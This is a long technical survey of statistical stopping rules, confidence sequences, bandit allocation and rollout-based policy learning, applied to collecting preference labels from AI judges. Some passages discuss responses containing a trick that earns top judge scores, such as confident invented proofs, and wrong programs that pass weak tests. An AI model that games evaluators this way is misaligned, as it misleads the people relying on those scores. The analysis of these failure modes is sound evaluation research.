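Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer votes on average under either hypothesis. The theorem covers only the two hypotheses themselves, here 70% and 30%, which the experimenter must choose by deciding how small a preference is worth detecting. Testing 55% against 45% instead raises the required lead from 4 votes to 15. A pair at 55% then takes 136 votes on average, compared with about 280 for a test with a fixed number of votes. An exact tie takes 225 on average, and even a pair at 70% takes about 38.

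### Why repeated checking inflates the error

An ordinary significance test doesn't require naming two hypotheses, but its guarantee covers only a single look at a number of votes chosen in advance. Running the test after every vote and stopping once the p-value falls below 5% breaks that guarantee, because each extra look is another chance for a false positive. If A gets lucky early on, the test stops there, even though later votes would have cancelled the lead.

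According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, testing at a 5% threshold produces a false positive 8% of the time with two checks of the data, 14% with five, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited checks, the rate is 100%, because the largest swings of an average, measured in standard errors, keep growing slowly as votes accumulate and eventually cross any fixed threshold. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated choices between equally attractive options and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values severely inflated the false-positive rate, while a method designed for continuous checking kept it below 5%.

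For preference labels, the damage is in pairs where B really is better and an early run of votes for A ends the comparison.

If the number of looks at the data is known beforehand, a stricter threshold at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at the intended level. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's calculation that ten looks raise this rate from 5% to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% per look brings it back to 5%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, use this kind of test to compare models on successive batches of questions, and it would also suit judge calls that arrive in batches.

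A *union bound* is cruder but more flexible. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. Keeping the total at 5% over ten looks therefore allows 0.5% per look, which is stricter than McPherson's 1.07% because the bound doesn't account for the data that successive looks share. The bound also works with no limit on the number of looks. If look t gets an error allowance of δ/(t(t + 1)), the allowances sum to δ over infinitely many looks, so the total never exceeds δ however long the comparison lasts. A similar allowance explains the t² in the margin of Successive Elimination.

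Checking less often allows a tighter bound. Checking at 10, 20, 40 and 80 votes means four checks instead of eighty. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, space their checks geometrically in this way. A comparison may then continue for some time after the evidence is sufficient, but they also give a wider margin that allows checks in between.

### Races that use the range or the variance

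*Hoeffding Races* (Maron and Moore, 1993) uses a union bound to choose among prediction models. Its method works like Successive Elimination, with one random data point per round and a Hoeffding margin around each model's average error. With m models and n data points there are n·m margins, so each gets an error allowance of δ/(n·m). On a robot-control problem, the race cut 95 models to 6 with 15,637 predictions instead of 92,340. On a billiards problem, 75 models survived and the race saved only a tenth of the work, because most models performed about equally well.

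Two scored responses can race in the same way, stopping when their intervals separate. Hoeffding's margin depends on the range of possible scores, though, and not on how much they actually vary. A judge that wavers by half a point gets the same margin as one that swings across the whole scale. Mnih and colleagues replace it with the *empirical Bernstein* margin, which uses the observed standard deviation s:

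Hoeffding: R · √( ln(2/δ) / (2t) )

empirical Bernstein: s · √( 2·ln(3/δ) / t ) + 3R · ln(3/δ) / t

Here R is the range and t is the number of scores. The range now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/t. For a judge with a 1-to-10 scale, a standard deviation of 0.45 points and δ = 5%, a thousand calls give margins of 0.39 points with Hoeffding and 0.15 with Bernstein. At a hundred calls, both margins are about 1.2 points, and at ten, the Bernstein margin is wider than the scale. Low variance therefore helps this method little with the handful of calls a response usually gets.

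Mnih and colleagues used both kinds of race to choose a setting for nearest-neighbour prediction. On robot-arm data, the Hoeffding race saved no work and the Bernstein race saved 45%. On a yes-or-no classification task, the savings were 15% and 29%. Yes-or-no outcomes benefit least because, for a given mean, they have the highest variance that the range allows. Judge votes on a near tie are an extreme case because their variance is close to the maximum. In *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) likewise found that Hoeffding's margin was tighter on a task where returns varied a lot relative to their range, and that Bernstein's was tighter on another task. Their race sorts policies into selected, discarded and undecided, and resamples only the undecided ones.

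### Confidence sequences and betting

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each vote, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − α. Anyone may look at every interval and stop for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula for one. Scaled to votes counted as 0 or 1, it is

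average ± 0.85 · √( ( ln ln(2t) + 0.72·ln(10.4/α) ) / t )

After 100 votes with α = 5%, the margins compare as follows:

| Method | Margin after 100 votes | Valid if checked after every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | ±9.8 points | No |
| Hoeffding, one look | ±13.6 points | No |
| Confidence sequence | ±20.0 points | Yes |
| Hoeffding with allowance δ/(t(t + 1)) | ±25.4 points | Yes |

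Howard and colleagues recommend the formula only where simplicity is vital. A version that must be computed numerically is at most twice as wide as the normal approximation, from small samples to very large ones.

*Testing by betting* produces sequences of this kind from an imaginary game. Take the claim that the judge votes for A at most half the time, and bet against it with a starting wealth of 1. Before each vote, choose a stake λ between 0 and 2. The vote then multiplies the wealth by

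1 + λ(x − ½), with x = 1 for A and x = 0 for B

If the claim is true, no bet is favourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Suppose a bettor stops if their wealth reaches 1/α, which happens with probability P. That outcome alone contributes P/α to the expected wealth, so P is at most α. This bound is *Ville's inequality*, and it means a 5% test can reject the claim whenever the wealth reaches 20.

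The stakes affect how fast the evidence builds up, but not the guarantee. With λ = 2, each vote for A doubles the wealth, so five in a row bring it past 20, but a single vote for B reduces it to zero for good. With λ = 0.8, a vote for A multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a vote for B by 0.6, so passing 20 takes nine votes for A in a row. If A's true chance is 70%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.7·ln 1.4 + 0.3·ln 0.6 = 0.082 per vote, and reaching ln 20 = 3.0 takes at least 36 votes on average. The SPRT took only 9 because it had to rule out just the 30% hypothesis, whereas the bettor has to rule out everything up to 50%. A second game, betting on B, covers the opposite order.

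Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, play a separate game for each possible mean m, with m in place of ½ and x as any score from 0 to 1. The confidence set contains every m for which the bettor's wealth hasn't reached 1/α. The stakes can depend on earlier scores, so the set can be smaller when the scores have low variance. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals correspond to particular betting strategies.

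### Too close to call

On an exact tie, the two betting games will most likely never end, so a practical rule needs either a way to stop without a verdict or a third verdict.

An *indifference zone* is a range of differences too small to matter. The SPRT has an implicit one between 30% and 70%, but it still returns a winner there. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, make the zone explicit when testing whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or made a negligible difference. They run four one-sided betting tests, each with a threshold of 2/α. Whichever verdict is correct, a wrong one requires a false rejection in one of two tests, so its probability is at most α.

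With a zone from 40% to 60%, a verdict of "tie" has to rule out both ends. If the true rate is 50%, the natural log of the wealth from the best bet against one end grows by only 0.020 per vote on average, so reaching a wealth of 40 takes more than 180 votes on average. Proving a tie therefore takes far more votes than a single label is usually worth. Capping the votes per pair and dropping any pair still undecided at the cap takes far fewer.

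In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study this kind of abstention for votes among a model's own answers. Their rule stops early, uses the whole budget and takes the majority, or abstains. They also prove that certifying the more common of two answers requires the usual 1/Δ² samples, so some abstentions are unavoidable under any fixed budget. Their guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is weaker than limiting them as a share of the questions the rule answers. If a rule labels only one pair in ten, a 5% limit on all pairs would allow half of its labels to be wrong.

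Bayesian rules use the probability that A is truly preferred, given the votes and a prior. With a flat prior on the judge's vote probability, a 4–0 result gives A a 97% chance and a 9–5 result only 85%, because a longer contest suggests that the vote probability is near 50%. The SPRT treats the two results as equal evidence because it considers only vote probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the prior matches the pool of pairs, the Bayesian probabilities remain correct however often they are checked. But a flat prior gives no weight to a vote probability of exactly 50%, and for a pair with that probability, a rule that stops at 95% will eventually name a winner.

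Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, evaluates models with a different Bayesian criterion, stopping when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. With the default 97% interval and a width of 5 percentage points, a rate near 50% takes about 1,900 votes. This criterion is sensible for measuring a pass rate, but a preference label depends only on which side of 50% the rate is on.

Dropping undecided pairs also changes which labels survive. Suppose a pool contains 450 clear pairs where the judge votes for the better response 90% of the time, 50 where a bias makes it vote for the worse one 90% of the time, and 500 near ties where the better one gets 55%. Compare 19 votes on every pair with a rule that requires a lead of four within eight votes and drops the rest:

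| Pairs | Labels, 19 votes each | Of these, wrong | Labels, lead of four within eight | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 clear | 450 | 0 | 435 | 0 |
| 50 with a biased judge | 50 | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| 500 near ties | 500 | 165 | 189 | 58 |
| Total | 1,000 | 215 | 672 | 106 |

The capped rule uses about 6,100 votes instead of 19,000 and lowers the share of wrong labels from 21.5% to 16%, mostly because the set contains fewer near ties. The labels on the remaining near ties are still wrong 31% of the time, because a lead of four is equally strong evidence whether it comes after four votes or forty. The rule also keeps almost all the biased labels, and their share of the errors rises from 23% to 45%. Most of the remaining pairs are easy, and if the model being trained already ranks them correctly, training on them with DPO's loss changes it less.

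### Votes that depend on each other

The SPRT multiplies the likelihood ratios for individual votes, which is correct only if the votes are independent. If a judge that is right 70% of the time always repeats its first verdict, four votes carry only as much evidence as one, and stopping at a lead of four gives an error rate of 30% instead of 3.3%. If the judge repeats its previous verdict half the time and otherwise votes afresh, the error rate is 18%.

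The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas requires only that the expected score, given all earlier scores, stays the same, which is a weaker condition than independence. Howard and colleagues relax even this condition, and their intervals then cover the running average of those expected scores. But that average may not be the quantity of interest, for example when all calls on a pair share one flawed rubric. Writing a new rubric for each call turns such flaws into noise that averaging can reduce, but it requires an extra generation per vote.

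A simpler remedy works for presentation order, which is to ask the judge in both orders and count the two calls as one observation, worth 0, ½ or 1. Suppose A gets 85% of the votes when the judge sees it first and 55% when the judge sees it second. Alternating the order between observations makes the expected score alternate between these two values, which violates the betting condition. Combining the two calls gives a constant expected score of 70%, and the betting formula works unchanged with a score of ½.

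## Calculating whether to add candidates or evaluations

The best-arm theorems mostly take the candidates as given. But a language model can write as many responses to a prompt as the budget allows, so the number of candidates is also a choice. With more candidates, the best one is likely to be better, but each gets fewer evaluations, which makes the best one harder to identify.

### A Gaussian model

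Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a response at 1.0 is one standard deviation better than average. Each evaluation adds independent noise with variance σ². The model writes N responses, each gets m evaluations, and we keep the one with the highest average score. We want to estimate the true quality of the response we keep.

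The average scores have variance 1 + σ²/m, so the highest of the N has an expected value of E_N · √(1 + σ²/m). Here E_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables, which is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. Part of that high score is luck. With normal distributions, the expected true quality of a response is its average score divided by 1 + σ²/m, and therefore

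expected true quality of the apparent best = E_N / √(1 + σ²/m)

The table applies this to a budget of 64 evaluations with σ = 2, assuming that generating responses does not count toward the budget. The last column is for preference pairs, discussed below.

| Candidates × evaluations each | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Best and worst in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 | 5.24 | 1.05 | 5% |
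| 32 × 2 | 3.58 | 1.19 | 2% |
| 16 × 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1% |
| 8 × 8 | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1% |
| 4 × 16 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 3% |

Sixteen candidates with four evaluations each do best, but anything from 8 to 32 candidates loses at most 7%. The best number of candidates depends much more on the noise. Among these splits, it is 64 at σ = 0.5, 32 at σ = 1, 16 at σ = 2 and 8 at σ = 4, so it halves each time the noise doubles.

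A larger budget should go mostly to adding candidates. With 1,024 evaluations and σ = 2, the best split into powers of two is 128 candidates with 8 evaluations each, which gives an expected quality of 2.12. Going from 64 evaluations to 1,024 multiplies the best number of candidates by eight but only doubles the evaluations of each. Each doubling of the budget in that range adds a little over 0.2 to the expected quality.

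Plant breeders have worked on the same problem for decades, with plots of land instead of judge calls. Iowa State University's *Selection Response* gives their standard formula as R = i·h²·σₚ. This matches the formula above if i is E_N, h² is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from true quality, and σₚ is the standard deviation of those scores. *Optimal Replication in Selection Experiments* (1996) also finds that the value of a trial rises only logarithmically with the number of plots.

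A result from plant breeding is useful for training loops that keep several responses per prompt. Silva Filho's *Optimizing the number of progenies and replications in plant breeding experiments* compares growing every line on one plot with growing half as many lines on two plots each. One plot each is better at any noise level if the breeder keeps more lines than 18.5% of the number of plots. At a noise level equivalent to σ = 2, the threshold is about 12%. With 64 evaluations, a team that keeps the top 16 responses for fine-tuning should therefore score 64 responses once rather than 32 twice, although scoring 32 twice is better if it keeps only the top response.

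Experiments with language models show a similar preference for breadth as budgets grow. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had a model write S solutions to each mathematics problem and then generate V written checks of each solution. They measured the cost as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution, and found that the best split grows with the compute budget C as

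S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With sixteen times the budget, the best split is then about five times as many solutions and three times as many checks of each. At small budgets, a simple majority vote among the solutions' final answers worked better than checking, which needed eight times as much compute to match it.

### When candidates cost more than evaluations

If generating each response uses as much of the budget as four evaluations, then N candidates with m evaluations each use N(4 + m) units. With the same budget of 64, generating sixteen candidates would leave nothing for evaluating them.

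| Candidates | Evaluations each | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.89 |

The best number of candidates falls from 16 to 7 or 8. If a response uses as much of the budget as sixteen evaluations, it falls to 3, with five evaluations each, up from four, and an expected quality of 0.63. In this example, then, when responses use more of the budget, the best plan is to generate fewer of them and evaluate each one only slightly more.

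### Taking the best and the worst

A preference pair also needs a loser, and the obvious choice is the response with the lowest average score. By symmetry, its expected true quality is the negative of the winner's. The expected gap between them is therefore twice the winner's expected quality, or 2.50 for sixteen candidates with four evaluations each, and the same split of the budget between candidates and evaluations maximises both.

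Choosing the two extremes also makes the label much more reliable, because the true gap between them is usually large, as it is for a candidate dropped early in an elimination. With 64 candidates and one evaluation of each, the apparent best and worst are in the wrong order only about 5% of the time, compared with 35% for two responses picked at random from the same 64.

By this measure, eight candidates are about as good as sixteen. The better split for training depends on whether a wide gap makes a pair more useful to learn from, and we can't determine that from the Gaussian model.

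### Adding an error that repetition can't remove

Suppose the judge also misjudges each response by a fixed amount, the same on every call. If these amounts are normally distributed with variance τ² and unrelated to quality, the formula becomes

expected true quality = E_N / √(1 + τ² + σ²/m)

More evaluations shrink only the last term. With τ = 1, the expected quality of the winner among sixteen candidates can't exceed 1.25 even with unlimited judge calls, compared with 1.77 for an unbiased judge. Because the bias makes extra evaluations per candidate less useful, the best split moves toward more candidates.

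A different kind of bias moves it the other way. Suppose instead that 2% of responses contain a trick that always earns the top score, such as a confident but invented proof, and that these responses have a true quality of −2. With N candidates, the chance that at least one of these responses is in the pool and wins is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 8% for 4 candidates, 28% for 16 and 73% for 64.

| Candidates × evaluations each | No bias | Bias with τ = 1 | 2% of responses fool the judge |
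|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 | 1.05 | 0.96 | −1.16 |
| 32 × 2 | 1.19 | 1.03 | −0.33 |
| 16 × 4 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 0.35 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 4 × 16 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Whether adding candidates helps depends on which responses get the judge's very highest scores, not just on whether the judge is biased. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those at the top of the score range. Selecting by a score that combined several judges and reward models gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to one judge.

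Iyengar also measured the effect of extra calls with real judges. Each call went to one of eight language models at random, and a majority vote decided whether to accept an answer. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, using nine calls instead of one reduced the acceptance of wrong answers and raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

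That gain does not account for how much of the budget the calls use. When each call used as much of the budget as a new answer, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best split on GPQA, and always making one scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH-500, always making one call scored within 0.1 points of the best split.

No fixed number of calls is right for both, so it makes sense to run a small pilot with known answers first. Iyengar fits a model of the judges' errors to such a pilot and uses it to choose the split between candidates and evaluations. On problems outside the pilot, the best version of this method for each task came within 0.7 points of the best split in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. A pilot without known answers can estimate σ from repeated scores of the same response, but it can't separate true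 quality from a bias that repeats.

### How common are good candidates?

Real response qualities needn't follow a bell curve. On a hard prompt where 1% of responses are right and the rest are wrong, sixteen responses include a right one only 15% of the time, and more evaluations can't raise that chance. The theory of *infinitely-armed bandits* covers the more general case, where each new candidate's mean comes from a fixed, usually unknown distribution and the algorithm can always draw another candidate instead of re-evaluating an old one.

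Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, studied the fixed-budget version. They describe how common good candidates are with a number β:

P(a new candidate is within ε of the best possible) ≈ ε^β

One candidate in a hundred is within 0.01 of the best possible if β = 1, but only one in a hundred million is if β = 4. The best of K draws typically falls short of the best possible by about K^(−1/β), and n evaluations can measure a mean only to within about 1/√n at best. Setting these two errors equal gives K = n^(β/2), which is the number of candidates the algorithm draws, up to a constant, when β is below 2. When β is above 2, n^(β/2) is more than the number of evaluations, so the algorithm draws about n/log n candidates instead, and most get very few evaluations.

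With 10,000 evaluations and β = 1, this gives around 100 candidates, ignoring constants. If the evaluations are split equally, the same balancing argument gives K = n^(1/3), so there should be only around 20 candidates. The algorithm can handle more because it soon stops sampling the weak ones, so a team that uses elimination should probably start with more candidates than the Gaussian tables suggest.

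With a budget of n samples, the expected shortfall from the best possible candidate shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) for β below 2 and n^(−1/β) above it, and Carpentier and Valko prove that no algorithm can do much better. Halving the shortfall takes four times the budget when good candidates are common (β below 2) and sixteen times when β = 4. Carpentier and Valko assume that quality has an upper limit, so their result doesn't cover the Gaussian model, in which quality is unbounded.

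The fixed-confidence version asks for a candidate in the top fraction α, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that K draws all miss that fraction is (1 − α)^K, which is at most e^(−αK). Allowing half of δ for this failure gives

K = (1/α) · ln(2/δ)

or 37 candidates for the top 10% at δ = 5%, and 369 for the top 1%. Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan (2017), in *PAC Identification of a Bandit Arm Relative to a Reward Quantile*, draw this many and run Median Elimination on them. The cost depends on how rare the target is instead of on the total number of candidates, so it stays finite even when the supply is endless. For a loop that needs several good responses, *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2018) extends the problem to finding k candidates in the top fraction ρ.

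*Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (Aziz, Anderton and colleagues, 2018) also allows a tolerance ε, since many candidates may fall just below the top-α boundary. In this framework, α controls how much effort goes into finding good candidates, and ε controls how much goes into telling them apart.

Drawing all the candidates first and then finding the best makes the cost grow as the square of log(1/δ), because a stricter δ requires both more candidates and more evaluations of each. Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, avoid this. Their algorithm estimates the score that marks the top fraction, then tests new candidates one at a time and accepts the first that is clearly good enough. It needs on the order of

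log(1/α) · log(1/δ) / (α·ε²)

evaluations, which is optimal apart from the log(1/α) factor. By this formula, finding a candidate in the top 1% costs about twenty times as much as finding one in the top 10%.

All of this requires some idea of how common good responses are. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) points out that someone who knows only the tolerance can't tell in advance how many candidates to consider. Carpentier and Valko show that an algorithm can estimate β from samples, but the estimate would be very rough for a single prompt with a few dozen responses. Estimating it from a pool of similar prompts seems more realistic.

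### Are near ties worth resolving?

Near ties cost the most to resolve, and getting one wrong loses only the gap Δ, which suggests leaving them alone. The expected loss from a comparison with m evaluations of each response is

Δ · P(wrong order) = Δ · Φ( −Δ·√(m/2) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, this gives:

| True gap | Wrong order, 4 evaluations each | Expected loss | Expected loss, 16 evaluations each | Loss avoided |
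|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.240 | 0.079 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.051 |

Choosing between the two responses in the near tie is almost a coin flip, yet the expected loss is no higher than for the easy pair. Twenty-four extra evaluations reduce the expected loss over fifty times as much for the middle pair as for the near tie. Reaching a 5% error rate would take about 2,200 evaluations of each response for the near tie, compared with 22 for the middle pair.

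Several theorists have built this reasoning into their objectives. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) argue that the gap between two responses can be arbitrarily close to zero, so finding the single best response isn't a sensible goal for preference data. They minimise the shortfall in quality instead. *Adaptive Multiple-Arm Identification* (2017) takes a similar approach to choosing several candidates at once, and needs a new measure of hardness because it counts errors by their total size. Li and colleagues find that when the goal is a candidate above a fixed target, a candidate very close to the target adds no more to the difficulty than one as good as the best.

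The argument is sound when each choice matters only on its own and Δ measures everything that matters. Training labels often fail the first condition. Suppose one habit, such as checking units at the end of a calculation, improves every response by 0.1. If two responses differ only in this habit and each is evaluated once, the label is right 51.4% of the time. Over 10,000 such pairs, though, the responses with the habit win about 5,141 times and lose 4,859, and the chance that most labels favor the responses without it is less than 1%.

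Discarding every near tie would lose this signal, but the example doesn't justify evaluating each pair deeply. The roughly 4,400 evaluations that settle one near tie could instead cover 2,200 prompts, with each of the two responses evaluated once. The average difference would then show with the same confidence that the habit helps across prompts. Judge biases also accumulate across prompts. If the judge adds 0.3 to the scores of longer responses, it will tend to prefer them in near ties on every prompt, and using more prompts will strengthen the false evidence that length improves a response.

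Elimination methods are also poorly suited to optimizing a total over many problems. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, divided samples among travelling-salesman problems and kept the best route found for each. One rule used twenty trial samples per problem to predict the benefit of further samples, and it achieved 88–93% of the possible improvement. Successive halving did worse because it is designed to find one winner.

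The other condition fails when two answers appear tied but one has a serious flaw that the judge rarely notices. Suppose two answers give the same medical advice, but one includes a dangerous dose that the judge notices on 10% of calls, lowering its score from 8 to 2. The average scores differ by only 0.6, which looks unimportant. With eight calls, there is a 43% chance that the judge never notices the dose, and it takes 29 calls to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. In this case, more evaluations of each answer are worthwhile, and a single very low score should count for more than the average does.

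Repeating an evaluation doesn't help if it can't detect the flaw. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with a much larger set of tests for the same problems. Among the wrong programs, 1.5% of those written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. These programs get the same score as correct ones however many times the original tests run, so telling them apart requires a different test.

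## Experiments in control problems and games

Long before language models, researchers trained policies on labels they obtained by comparing rollouts. They used small simulations, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, which let them repeat a whole training run hundreds of times. The theorems so far concern only the labels, but these experiments also measured how well the resulting policies performed.

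### Choosing an action as a classification problem

In 2003, Lagoudakis and Parr introduced *rollout classification policy iteration*. A policy here chooses an action in each *state* of the simulation. For the pole, the state consists of its angle and angular velocity, and the actions are to push the cart left, push it right or do nothing. The method starts from any policy, even a random one, and repeats four steps:

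1. Pick a set of states.
2. In each state, try each action K times. A trial takes that action once, lets the current policy choose every later action, and records the total reward.
3. If one action's average is significantly higher than every other action's, add the state to the training set with that action as its label. Otherwise, discard the state.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the state. This classifier is the new policy.

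Each round runs K rollouts, or trials, for every action in every state. A state corresponds to a prompt, an action to a candidate and a trial to an evaluation. In *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008) found that most of these rollouts went to states where the actions were equally or almost equally good. Others were wasted on states where the best action was obvious long before the K trials were over.

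### Sampling a state only until it has a label

Their alternative keeps a pool of states and picks one at a time, running one rollout of each action there. Once an action is clearly ahead, the state goes into the training set and a new random state replaces it in the pool. They tried four rules for picking the next state. Here c is the number of times the algorithm has sampled a state, m is the total number of samples so far, and Δ̂ is the observed gap between the state's two best actions:

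- Count picks the state with the fewest samples.
- SuccE does the same, but also drops states that look hopeless, in the manner of Successive Elimination.
- SUCB1 picks the state with the highest Δ̂ + √(1/(1 + c)).
- SUCB2 picks the state with the highest Δ̂ + √(ln m/(1 + c)).

SUCB1 and SUCB2 are modelled on UCB, but their arms are states instead of actions. They favour states that will probably yield a label soon, so they tend to leave states with nearly tied actions until later.

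An action counts as clearly ahead when

Δ̂ ≥ R · √( ln((A − 1)/δ) / (2c) )

where A is the number of actions, R is the range of the returns and δ is the permitted error rate. With three actions, R = 1 and an observed gap of 0.1, this takes 70 samples at δ = 0.5 and 265 at δ = 0.01. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is valid for a single value of c fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm applies it after every sample, so the true error rate can exceed δ.

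Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis tested the rules on two standard problems with random noise in the actions. In the pendulum problem, a policy succeeded if it kept the pole up for at least 1,000 steps. In the mountain-car problem, a car whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to build up speed, and a policy succeeded if it reached the top in under 75 steps. They tried 75 combinations of δ, the number of labelled states and the sampling limit, and ran each combination five times, for 375 runs per method. The original method also used the new stopping formula, so any difference came from how the methods allocated rollouts.

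After 4,000 samples per run on the pendulum, SUCB1 had produced 180 successful policies, about six times as many as the original method. The original method had no successes below 2,000 samples and ended with less than half as many as the new rules. The four rules ended with similar totals, but SUCB1 got there fastest. It was also ahead on the mountain car, by a smaller margin. Overall, the new rules needed up to ten times fewer rollouts for equally good policies. Rejecting unpromising states brought no further improvement.

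### Loose labels and many states

The value of δ made little difference to the results. On the mountain car, even δ = 0.5 often gave good policies, while δ = 0.001 made it hard to collect any labels at all. The number of labelled states mattered most. Below a certain number, none of the algorithms found a good policy.

A simple case helps explain why such a loose setting can work. Suppose rollouts succeed 80% of the time after one action and 20% of the time after another. With R = 1 and δ = 0.5, the rule usually stops the first time the two outcomes differ. It uses an average of 1.7 rollouts of each action, and the label is wrong about 5% of the time. With δ = 0.01, it uses about 7 rollouts of each action, and the label is almost never wrong. The loose setting therefore labels about four times as many states for the same budget. If the success rates are 60% and 50%, the loose setting's labels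 are wrong 37% of the time, but those mistakes matter much less because the two actions are almost equally good.

Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis reported how many policies succeeded, not how many labels were correct, so the mountain-car result doesn't mean that a policy learned from labels that were half wrong. They suggest that errors did little harm because the problems weren't very random, so a few rollouts often sufficed, and because the classifier, a neural network with ten hidden units, may have smoothed over isolated mistakes. They add that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known state might tolerate fewer errors.

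Returns on the mountain car can in principle lie anywhere between −100 and 0, so the strict guarantee requires R = 100. With that value, the formula needs 10,000 times as many samples as with R = 1, and early runs failed. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis switched to R = 1 because the first action rarely changed the final return by more than 1. This made the method usable but gave up the strict guarantee.

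The companion paper *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) compares Count with equal allocation mathematically. Equal allocation needs on the order of 1/ε² samples in every state to detect the smallest gap that matters, ε. Count uses that many only on near ties, and the paper estimates that this reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 1/ε². However, its calculation supports the full factor only if near ties are rare. If the share of states with a gap below ε is proportional to ε, adding up the samples gives a saving of about 1/ε, which at ε = 0.1 is tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

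### Dividing rollouts among the actions

In these experiments, every action in a state got the same number of rollouts. Preliminary tests had suggested that dividing them unequally saved little, but there were only three actions. In *Rollout Allocation Strategies for Classification-based Policy Iteration*, Gabillon, Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh (2010) added redundant actions to bring the total to as many as 100. They gave each state the same budget, then compared splitting it equally among the actions with using Successive Rejects. To isolate the effect of allocation, they kept every state's label, even when it was uncertain.

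The Successive Rejects formula departs further from an equal split when there are more actions. With 3 actions and an average budget of 10 rollouts each, the two finalists get 11 rollouts each, only one more than under an equal split. With 100 actions and the same average, the first action is dropped after 2 rollouts and the two finalists get about 97 each.

Averaged over 1,000 runs, Successive Rejects produced more accurate labels and better policies than an equal split. In the mountain car problem, its policies reached the top up to 70 steps sooner, and the advantage grew with the number of actions. But the gains appeared only at intermediate budgets. With 100 actions, 10 states and an average of 2 rollouts per action, both methods produced poor training sets. With large budgets, an equal split was also accurate enough. Results on the pendulum followed the same pattern.

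In these tests, the difference between the methods grew with the number of states. Gabillon and colleagues nevertheless expected it to stop growing, and perhaps disappear, with very large training sets, because a simple classifier can average out many labelling errors. Better allocation within each state would then matter less.

They also proposed a rule for choosing among states but didn't report results for it. For each state, the rule calculates how much better another action could plausibly be than the current favourite, then samples the state where that difference is largest. It therefore favours states where a wrong label could do a lot of harm, unlike SUCB1, which favours states that are easy to label.

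### Keeping every clear pair

Step 3 of the original method discards a state unless one action beats all the others. If two actions are tied for best and both are far better than a third, the state adds nothing to the training set, even though the rollouts have shown which action to avoid. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues instead kept every pair of actions that differed significantly and trained a model to rank the actions, which requires no extra rollouts.

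They tested it on the pendulum and mountain car with 3 to 17 actions, adding pushes of intermediate strength. The table gives the share of states that produced at least one label and the average number of preference pairs per state.

| Problem | Actions | States used, clear winner needed | States used, any clear pair | Pairs per state, clear winner needed | Pairs per state, any clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
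| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 1.6 | 5.8 |
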